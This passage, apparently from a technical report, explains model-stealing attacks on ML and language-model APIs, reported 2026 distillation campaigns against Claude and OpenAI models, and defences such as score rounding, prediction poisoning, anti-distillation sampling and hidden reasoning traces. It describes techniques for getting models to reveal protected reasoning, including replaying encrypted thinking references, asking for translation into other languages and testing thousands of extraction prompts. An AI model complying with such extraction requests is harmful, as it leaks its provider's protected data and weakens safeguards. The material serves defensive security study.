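Here z is the original logit. One query reveals four such differences, and repeating it with other tokens gives as many logits as the attacker wants. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes a little over a million queries. Recovering the whole matrix requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

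The team tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

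The team recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. It did not try to recover the matrices of the other three models, to keep their weights secure.

### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had suggested that providers could remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities. Removing logit bias, however, would also disable legitimate uses such as steering a model's style.

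Refusing requests that combine logit biases with log-probabilities means the attack needs more queries, but does not prevent it. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token, then calculate the logits from the biases required. The team's best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

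Operators whose API lets customers bias tokens and returns log-probabilities can test their own service for this attack. They can give a large bias to a token that the model would almost never produce and check whether it appears among the returned log-probabilities. If it does, and its log-probability changes with the bias, any customer can carry out the attack.

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) discovered the same leak independently but disagreed about the remedy. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they argued that providers did not need to change their APIs. Customers can use the leak to recognise a model and to detect some kinds of update, which makes providers more accountable. This helps developers who have to notice unannounced changes, and the direct harm seems small. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of someone learning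 the last layer. However, it does reveal the model's width, which rivals can use to estimate its total size.

### How far this is from a whole frontier model

The last layer contains a small share of a large model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the calculation there is not linear.

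The attacks on ReLU networks don't work on language models. They depend on changing an input by a tiny amount, but a language model accepts only whole tokens, so there is no input between "rose" and "daisy" to try. Language models also contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens and which these attacks can't handle. Most language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so there is no sharp jump in slope to find. The attacks also need many accurate digits to get from one layer to the next, but language models' outputs have limited precision.

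Researchers have begun to work on some of these obstacles separately. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) deals with a smooth component found in many language models, but its method requires access to that component in isolation, which no commercial API offers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down the unknown matrix G. Language models normalise their hidden numbers so that they lie on a sphere, which puts the logits on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid determines G up to a rotation or reflection. The paper also shows that the logits can reveal a narrow layer one level deeper, though this gives the attacker only a dimension and not the weights.

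Frontier models are safe from exact recovery mainly because nobody knows how to work back from the answers to the inner layers, and a provider can't count on that lasting. If someone found a method, the cost of queries would not be much of an obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each contains 4 trillion bits. If every generated token came with 20 log-probabilities, each carrying 16 bits of new information, 12.5 billion tokens would be enough in principle. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $125,000. A real attack would need far more tokens, since most of those bits would repeat what the attacker already knew.

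## Training a copy on a model's answers

An attacker who can't calculate a model's weights can still train another model to give the same answers. The copy's structure and weights may differ from the original's. The method works on models of any size. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of using it on leading American models.

### Accuracy and fidelity

To copy the garden centre's flower-naming app, a rival chooses photographs to send it, records its answers and trains a local model on them, usually starting from a free pre-trained network. The rival then tests the copy on new photographs, comparing its answers with the true species to measure task accuracy and with the app's answers to measure fidelity. If the app names 90 of 100 test photographs correctly and the copy names 88, they may agree on as many as 98 photographs or as few as 78. They agree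 on 98 if the copy repeats all ten of the app's mistakes and adds two of its own, and on 78 if the two models never fail on the same photograph.

A competitor who wants to sell a flower app needs only an accurate copy. Fidelity matters when someone uses the copy to prepare photographs that fool the original, because the copy then has to fail on the same photographs as the original.

### Copying a classifier with unrelated photographs

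Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, showed that an attacker can copy a model without knowing its structure, its training data or what its classes mean. They trained four target models, one each for recognising 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic eye disease. They queried these models with photographs from large general collections. One collection, of 1.2 million photographs, had categories for about 1% of the bird species and none of the eye-disease grades.

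The copy learned from the target's scores, using the same loss that AReS uses to match a local model to a paid one. Even irrelevant photographs can be useful for training. If a photograph of a red kettle gets its highest scores for a few red birds, the copy learns that the target links red with those species.

Orekondy and colleagues also wrote a program that learned which categories of photograph to send. It favoured categories where the target gave high-confidence answers, where those answers covered many classes, and where the copy's answers still differed from the target's. In some settings this reduced the number of queries needed. They also made a copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30, which they called "reasonable".

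*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, compared with millions for attacks that generate their own images. However, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that the method relies on the attacker starting from a pre-trained network and receiving the full list of scores. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard test attack, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

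### Copying a language classifier with nonsense

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models that classify text or answer questions about it. Each target was a version of BERT, a language model published by Google, fine-tuned for one task. The attacker also started from BERT but had none of the task's training data. Some queries used text from Wikipedia, and others were strings of random words. A program made "questions" about a passage by drawing words from it at random, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

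The table lists each copy's accuracy, then its agreement with the target on the same real test examples. The last row uses F1, which measures how much the words of two answers overlap.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Copy, Wikipedia text, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% | 91.3% / 94.2% |
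| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% | 77.1% / 80.9% |
| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% | 66.0% / 73.0% |
| Yes/no questions, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% / 84.7% | Not reported |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 | Not applicable |

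The target's answers on the reviews were easy to copy. With a tenth of the queries, which would cost about $6, the copy made with Wikipedia text reached 89.6%. The yes/no result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, the copy's agreement with the target rose by twelve points, but its accuracy rose by only six.

On the reviews, the copy repeated about three-quarters of the target's mistakes. The target got 6.9% of the reviews wrong and the copy 8.6%, and they disagreed on 5.1%. Because there are only two classes, both must have been wrong on 5.2%. Some of those reviews are probably just hard, and an independent model would get them wrong too.

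A fair test of how closely a copy matches its target therefore needs a comparison with an independent model. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models on the same data, changing only the random starting point. On real questions, these models agreed with each other at 90.4 F1, while the best copy agreed with its target at 86.6. On nonsense questions made up about Wikipedia passages, the five models agreed at only 53.0, and the copy and target at 59.2. The copy had picked up some of the target's own responses to nonsense, but on real questions it was less like the target than a model trained separately on the same data was.

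Nonsense queries can work because the copy starts from BERT, which has already been trained on English, and only has to learn the task. Krishna and colleagues found that extraction was harder without that earlier training. The general models on sale or free to download have improved greatly since then, so attackers can now start from a much better model.

### What labels, scores, text and reasoning traces add

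Hiding the scores made little difference in these experiments. Accuracy fell by less than one point when Krishna and colleagues trained on labels alone. By contrast, in the AReS test on satellite photographs, hiding the scores removed almost all the benefit of querying the service. The number of queries probably explains the difference. AReS used 160 photographs, so it needed a lot of information from each answer, whereas tens of thousands of labels together contain enough.

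A text model's reply gives a copy much more to learn from than a single label. The attacker trains the copy exactly as in supervised fine-tuning, but uses the target's replies instead of ones written by staff. A 300-token reply gives the copy 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict. The reply does not include the probabilities the target assigned to alternative tokens. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original, technical form of distillation needs those probabilities. He considers "synthetic data" a better name for what companies now do with API answers.

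A reasoning trace adds the steps between question and answer. Suppose a customer asks how many 50-litre bags of compost will fill a raised bed measuring 2.4 by 1.2 by 0.3 metres. A copy trained on the answer "18 bags" may only learn to guess similar numbers. The trace shows how to multiply the sides to get 864 litres, divide by 50 to get 17.28 and round up. A copy trained on the trace can apply those steps to other beds, which is why providers often hide or summarise traces and attackers try to recover them.

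### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company was accusing seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer, and every count is a minimum.

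| Company and its models | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Activity described in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not named | 151 million | May to July | Used a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | Answered some of its own customers with Claude and saved exchanges |
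| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Recorded Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Not given | Resold access to Claude through a shell company |
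| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Not given | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |

The estimate for Alibaba grew quickly. In June it was 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds, a rate that a busy business customer could easily match.

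Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs used resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or used API keys stolen from legitimate customers. If the garden centre's key were stolen, the centre could pay for part of a rival lab's training data. The resellers may also record their customers' conversations and sell them. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks because the conversations come from real users.

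Anthropic's account of Moonshot should also concern developers who build on other companies' models. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed they were using Kimi. It also found names, email addresses and company data in sessions that several of the labs had forwarded. A developer whose requests were forwarded would have sent its customers' messages to a company with which it had no contract.

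### How the labs obtained hidden reasoning

Several of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces. Alibaba prompted the model to write its reasoning in its visible reply. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek requests that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to explain the reasoning behind it. This produces a plausible explanation, but it may differ from what the model wrote while solving the problem.

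Other methods target the model's original reasoning traces. Claude's API returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which the service uses to look up the trace later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected most of them, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

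OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign against the company's own models that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Encrypting a trace therefore does not keep it secret if the model can read it and a customer can get the model to repeat it.

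### What the accusers have published

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests to that company's product plans. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic has described the matches but not published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the labs, and it used the February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

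A provider's logs are better evidence of who sent the requests than of how the answers were used. Correctly identifying the lab does not prove that it trained a particular model on the answers, or that the training helped. Some logs may also contain direct evidence of training. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, which would have let Anthropic see part of the process.

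The US government made broader claims on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The seven labs in Anthropic's September report are all of these except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

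The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models the companies allegedly copied and the skills they wanted, but do not show how the agencies know this. At least one detail cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the early-2025 release date they give for R1. The agencies may have merged in findings about later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list is not precise enough to show which models were trained on which.

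The claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 are also hard to verify. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the September advisory repeated the claim. But Anthropic's own report says that the great majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in that ten-day period went to Opus, a different model.

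OpenAI was more cautious at first. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but it offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

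Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). These Chinese sources make it much harder to dismiss the practice as an American fabrication, although they do not confirm Anthropic's counts.

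### The replies from China

China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports this response and adds that the advisory provided no evidence. The ministry had also said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

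*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" from competitors. Tian made the comment in June, before Anthropic accused SenseTime. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

The Chinese side is right that distillation is standard, and Anthropic and the US agencies say so too. But the dispute is about permission, false accounts and scale, so the technique's ordinary uses do not rebut the accusation of fraud. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Lambert adds that academics and small US developers have long trained on API outputs against providers' terms, and that no provider has acted against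 them. The section on detecting and proving copying discusses whether breaking those terms is also illegal.

### How the exchange counts compare with training sets

Modern language models are trained in two main stages. Pre-training on trillions of tokens of general text gives them most of their knowledge, and post-training teaches them to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Developers training a copy use the original model's answers mainly for post-training.

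Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times as many as the Olmo set. Lambert also argued in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. That argument does not apply to the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted in two weeks.

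These totals probably overstate the useful training data. In a coding session, the software usually resends the whole conversation with each request. If a session has 40 exchanges and each adds 1,000 new tokens, the service processes 820,000 tokens, or about 20,000 per exchange, but only 40,000 of them are new. Labs also use many requests to prepare other data. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu and said most of them served to clean the copied outputs.

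Even after a twentyfold reduction, Alibaba's total would be several times the size of Olmo's set, which is easily enough to affect post-training. But Lambert points out that volume alone is a poor guide to the benefit, because researchers have often found that training on a particular model's answers unexpectedly makes the student worse.

### Does copying explain how rivals catch up?

Anthropic said in February that the labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. The NSA, CISA and FBI said distillation significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), the growing use of distillation could weaken US limits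 on chip sales to China, because developers there can draw on what American models can already do.

Training on a model's answers works well for behaviour that can be demonstrated, such as calling a tool, laying out a report or working through a type of problem. Lambert says a lab without its own training process for a skill can gain a great deal from a small amount of such data. But the copy learns only what the questions bring out, and the lab does not get the original's training software or the chips needed to run a large model.

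Lambert's main objection is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained has to produce the scored attempts itself. Producing them takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. Imitation also gives a copy little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it goes wrong on 1% of steps, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, and the original's successful transcripts may not show what to do after a mistake.

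The original model can also help with reinforcement learning, which weakens the objection. It can write the practice tasks and score the copy's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, although Lambert doubted that DeepSeek could have run live training through such scattered accounts.

The labs ran thousands of accounts to collect the answers, which suggests that they value them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be an informative exception. Its founder reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But this reflects what one company expected to lose by not distilling, and nobody has measured the actual loss.

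Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a difficult case for the simplest version of the claim. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's September warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Yet Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos, and that Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu did turn to another US lab's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The hacking skill could have come from that other model, from Zhipu's own training or from both.

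A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no figures. Copying probably saves rivals time and money in post-training. The public evidence does not show how many months it saves or support the claim that copying is the main reason they have caught up.

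### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

Providers also use filters separate from the model to block dangerous requests, and they ban accounts that keep sending them. A copy trained on the model's answers has neither protection unless its maker builds it.

The copy may also fail to learn the original model's refusals. A lab that collects answers to coding problems will see few refusals, and it can delete those. The copy then trains on thousands of helpful answers and almost no refusals. If the lab keeps the refusals, the copy can learn them like any other behaviour.

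Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, described in the section on fine-tuning, supports part of this explanation. Stanford researchers had generated Alpaca's answers with an OpenAI model, so training Llama on them was a small distillation experiment. The training made Llama much more likely to give harmful answers. Copied answers can therefore weaken safety training the student already has, but the experiment did not measure how much of the teacher's caution a new model would pick up.

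Anthropic went further, saying in February that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards and in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". It also reported that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. It published no test results for either claim.

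A finished model's safety also depends on what its maker adds. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models would avoid those subjects. A lab that can train a model to avoid politics can also train it to refuse requests for help with weapons. But if the lab publishes the weights, anyone can remove those refusals by fine-tuning.

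A tester can find out what safeguards a copy has lost by sending the same harmful requests to the original, the copy and the model the copy started from. If the copy complies more often than its starting model, the training weakened the safeguards that model already had. If it complies more often than the original but no more than its starting model, the original's safeguards did not carry over. When comparing the copy with the original, the tester should test the original both with and without its provider's filters, though usually only the provider can turn these off.

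## Limiting what each answer gives away

A provider can make its model harder to copy by leaving information out of its answers or adding errors to them, but either change also affects customers who aren't trying to copy it. With a classifier, the provider can alter the scores and keep the label correct. If a model returns only text, the provider has to change the wording or hide part of the text, usually the reasoning.

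### Rounding the scores or removing them

Rounding the scores is the simplest change. In the logistic regression example, an attacker calculated the plant model's weights, 0.8 and −0.5, from three exact scores. If the garden centre had rounded the scores to two decimals, the attacker would have received 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18, and calculated weights of 0.794 and −0.522. With one decimal, the results would have been 0.85 and −0.54, and extra queries would have reduced the error. Rounding works better against exact recovery of multi-layer networks, because those attacks need many accurate digits.

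Most customers lose little if the provider rounds scores to two decimals. The exceptions are developers who adapt a model by tracking how its scores change, since they need to see very small differences.

Returning only the label removes much more information. In the experiments with AReS and BERT, this hindered copies made from a small number of answers far more than copies made from tens of thousands. Honest customers can no longer pick out doubtful cases for a person to review, however few queries they make. A provider can reduce this loss by returning a coarse rating such as "likely", as Google does for adult content. It can also block only the risky combinations of settings, as OpenAI and Google did after researchers recovered the last layer of a language model.

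### Adding random noise

Suppose the flower app adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. If it draws a new error every time, a rival can send the same photograph 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.005. The provider can compute the error from the photograph so that the same file always gets the same error, but the rival can then change a few pixels to get a new one. Even without this averaging, random errors largely cancel out over many training steps when a rival trains on thousands of photographs.

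Noise does the most harm to honest customers when the top two scores are close. If the top two flowers score 0.48 and 0.46, independent errors of this size would reverse their order 39% of the time. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, the errors would almost never reverse it. The provider can reject any noise that changes the top label, but then the attacker can rely on that label.

### Prediction poisoning

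Because random errors cancel out, the provider can instead choose errors that all push a copy's training in a wrong direction. This method, called prediction poisoning, usually keeps the top label and limits how much the scores can change.

A copy learns from scores by minimising −Σₖ yₖ ln qₖ, where y is the list of scores it received and q is its own current list. Each training step pushes the copy's logits in the direction

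y − q

The provider looks for false scores ỹ for which ỹ − q points as far as possible from the honest direction.

For one photograph, the app's real scores are 0.60 for daisy, 0.30 for chamomile and 0.10 for rose. An untrained copy gives each flower 1/3. Training on the real scores would therefore push the copy's scores in the direction (0.27, −0.03, −0.23), which raises daisy, lowers rose and leaves chamomile nearly unchanged. The provider instead returns 0.51 for daisy, 0 for chamomile and 0.49 for rose. Daisy still has the highest score, but the copy now learns that the photograph looks like a rose and nothing like a chamomile.

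The table gives the angle between each training direction and the one the real scores would give. At 0° the copy trains exactly as it would on the real scores, and beyond 90° it moves away from them. The last column gives the angles later in training, when the copy's own scores are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25.

| What the copy trains on | Daisy | Chamomile | Rose | Angle at the start | Angle later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
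| Real scores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0° | 0° |
| Poisoned scores | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 | 81° | 170° |
| Top label only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 23° | 67° |

The poisoned scores do little harm at first, because the copy still has to learn that the flower is a daisy. Once the copy has learned this, the poisoned scores push it almost directly away from the real ones. The provider can't see the copy, so it has to use a stand-in model to estimate which way the poisoned scores will push it, and hope that the attacker's model responds similarly.

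In the last row, the attacker avoids the poisoning by discarding the scores and training only on the label "daisy". The provider can't poison the label because it has promised its customers a correct one. The attacker loses whatever the real scores would have added, but is no worse off than if the service had returned only labels. Poisoning therefore gives extra protection only against attackers who train on the scores.

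Honest customers may also trust the altered scores. The garden centre's app would tell someone that their daisy was nearly as likely to be a rose, and if it accepted only confident answers, it would send far too many photographs to staff. A tighter limit on the changes helps only partly. If the provider moved the scores half as far, to 0.555, 0.15 and 0.295, the later angle would still be 156°, and the app would still name the wrong flower as the second choice.

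### Anti-distillation sampling

A text model's replies contain no scores, but the provider can choose among many wordings of the same answer. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, choose the wording token by token. Their method favours tokens that are likely under the original model, called the teacher, and that would also harm a student model trained on them. It gives each possible next token v the score

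s(v) = ln p(v)/τ + λ · D(v)

and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Here p(v) is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, λ is the strength of the defence, and D(v) estimates how much training on v would damage the student. With λ = 0, the model writes normally.

The provider doesn't have the attacker's student, so it estimates D(v) with a small stand-in, or proxy. Let g be the direction in the proxy's weights θ that most increases its errors on some task, such as mathematics problems. Computing the effect of training on every possible token separately would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues use an approximation that needs only two versions of the proxy:

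D(v) ≈ [ln r(v; θ + εg) − ln r(v; θ)] / ε

where r is the proxy's probability for the token and ε is a small number. If damaging the proxy makes a token more likely, training on that token tends to cause the same kind of damage.

Suppose the assistant is explaining how much compost a raised bed needs, and the teacher gives "multiply" a probability of 60% and "first" 30%. If D is higher by 5 for "first" and λ is 0.1, the odds of "multiply" over "first" fall from 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Either word can start a correct explanation, and small shifts like this accumulate over the hundreds of word choices in a long trace.

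The method also made the teacher less accurate. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, a student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* Raising the temperature gave a much worse trade-off between the two. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy, and the provider also has to run the proxy for every token it sells.

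Measuring accuracy also misses some of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method sometimes made a model switch languages partway through its reasoning about an English question. The final answer could still be right, so a test that checked only answers would count this as a success, but it would be a failure for someone reading the reasoning to check a pesticide dose. An attacker may also be able to repair the student afterwards with reinforcement learning, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues.

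### DOGe and trace rewriting

*DOGe* (2025) puts the defence into the teacher's weights, so the provider doesn't have to run a proxy for each answer. It freezes the whole model except the last layer and retrains that layer with two aims, which one can write as minimising

L = L_task − λ · K

L_task is the ordinary training loss on correct answers. K is the difference between the teacher's next-token probabilities P and a proxy student's probabilities Q, measured as Σ P ln(P/Q) and averaged over several proxy students. L_task keeps the answers correct, K makes the wording unlike what a small model would write, and λ sets the balance between them.

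Honest users would probably see odd or long-winded reasoning. DOGe used a language model to judge whether the defended reasoning read naturally, instructing it to look for wordy treatment of simple calculations, needless rechecking, a robotic tone and explanations of every tiny step. Customers who pay by the token would also pay for the extra words.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) edits the teacher's reasoning traces after they are generated, without changing the teacher itself. In the practical version, a second model rewrites each trace under instructions to keep it useful to a reader but make it poor training material. A more direct version uses gradients to choose changes that increase a proxy student's errors. The rewriting can also add a hidden mark that helps the provider recognise a copy later.

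Rewriting the trace leaves the answer unchanged but makes every response slower and more expensive. For a 2,000-token trace, the second model has to read roughly 2,000 tokens and write another 2,000. The customer also receives a different trace from the one the model used. If the assistant orders the wrong compost, the rewritten trace may not contain the mistake that caused it.

An attacker who can recognise an altered trace can discard it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore changes only a few influential parts of the trace, so the rest stays coherent and the changes are harder to spot. This should also bother honest readers less, although they too will find it harder to tell which parts to trust.

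The published results for all these methods come from tests against a weak attacker. Libon and colleagues point out that the designers assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer without cleaning it up. The section on testing defences covers attackers who try harder.

Some providers already use related methods. Libon and colleagues describe leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code showed that the API could add descriptions of non-existent tools to a session without notifying the user. A student model trained on recordings of such sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

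### Why providers hide the reasoning

The most widely used defence for text models is withholding the reasoning trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI also shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning. In the compost example, the summary might read "Calculated the bed's volume and divided by the bag size". A student model trained on this summary would see which steps to take but not the calculations.

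To measure what this protects, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for a Chinese financial news site, gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems whose solutions software can check. The student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems.

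The gap is unlikely to come from the choice of problems, which gives the scores a standard error of under three points. But 71.8% is still a good score, so a rival who never sees the full reasoning can end up with a capable model. How much the summaries contributed to that score depends on the student's score before training.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces from coding and defensive security work beat those trained on summaries, even after both had some reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls reasoning traces a prime target for the same reason.

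Claude does better in long conversations if it can see its earlier reasoning, so Anthropic gives the developer an encrypted copy of the trace, in what it calls a thinking block. The developer can't read the block but sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model.

Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) describes how researchers recovered encrypted reasoning from commercial services. Willison reports that the attacks stopped working after the researchers told the providers.

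### Anthropic's defences as one system

Each of Anthropic's current defences makes a different workaround harder. Encryption does not stop an attacker from getting the model to repeat its reasoning, so the other measures limit where an encrypted block works, detect attempts to extract the reasoning, and make repeated attempts expensive.

The first limit ties a block of Claude's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that when a block is sent back, the API checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are still the same. Distillers commonly edit these to get at the reasoning. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the block and let Claude answer without that reasoning.

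Anthropic also prevents less capable models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of more advanced ones. On its newest models, it ties each block of reasoning to the account that created it and any linked accounts. A lab that saved thousands of conversations before losing its account therefore can't use a new account to keep extracting reasoning from them.

Anthropic introduced the conversation check in stages. It applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The company began with new accounts because most of the abuse it saw came from them. A distiller with an older account could still edit conversations on those last four models, although the other defences would apply.

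An attacker can also ask for the reasoning in a disguised form without altering the conversation. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to catch such requests. According to 许, the classifier has blocked attempts to have Claude translate its reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

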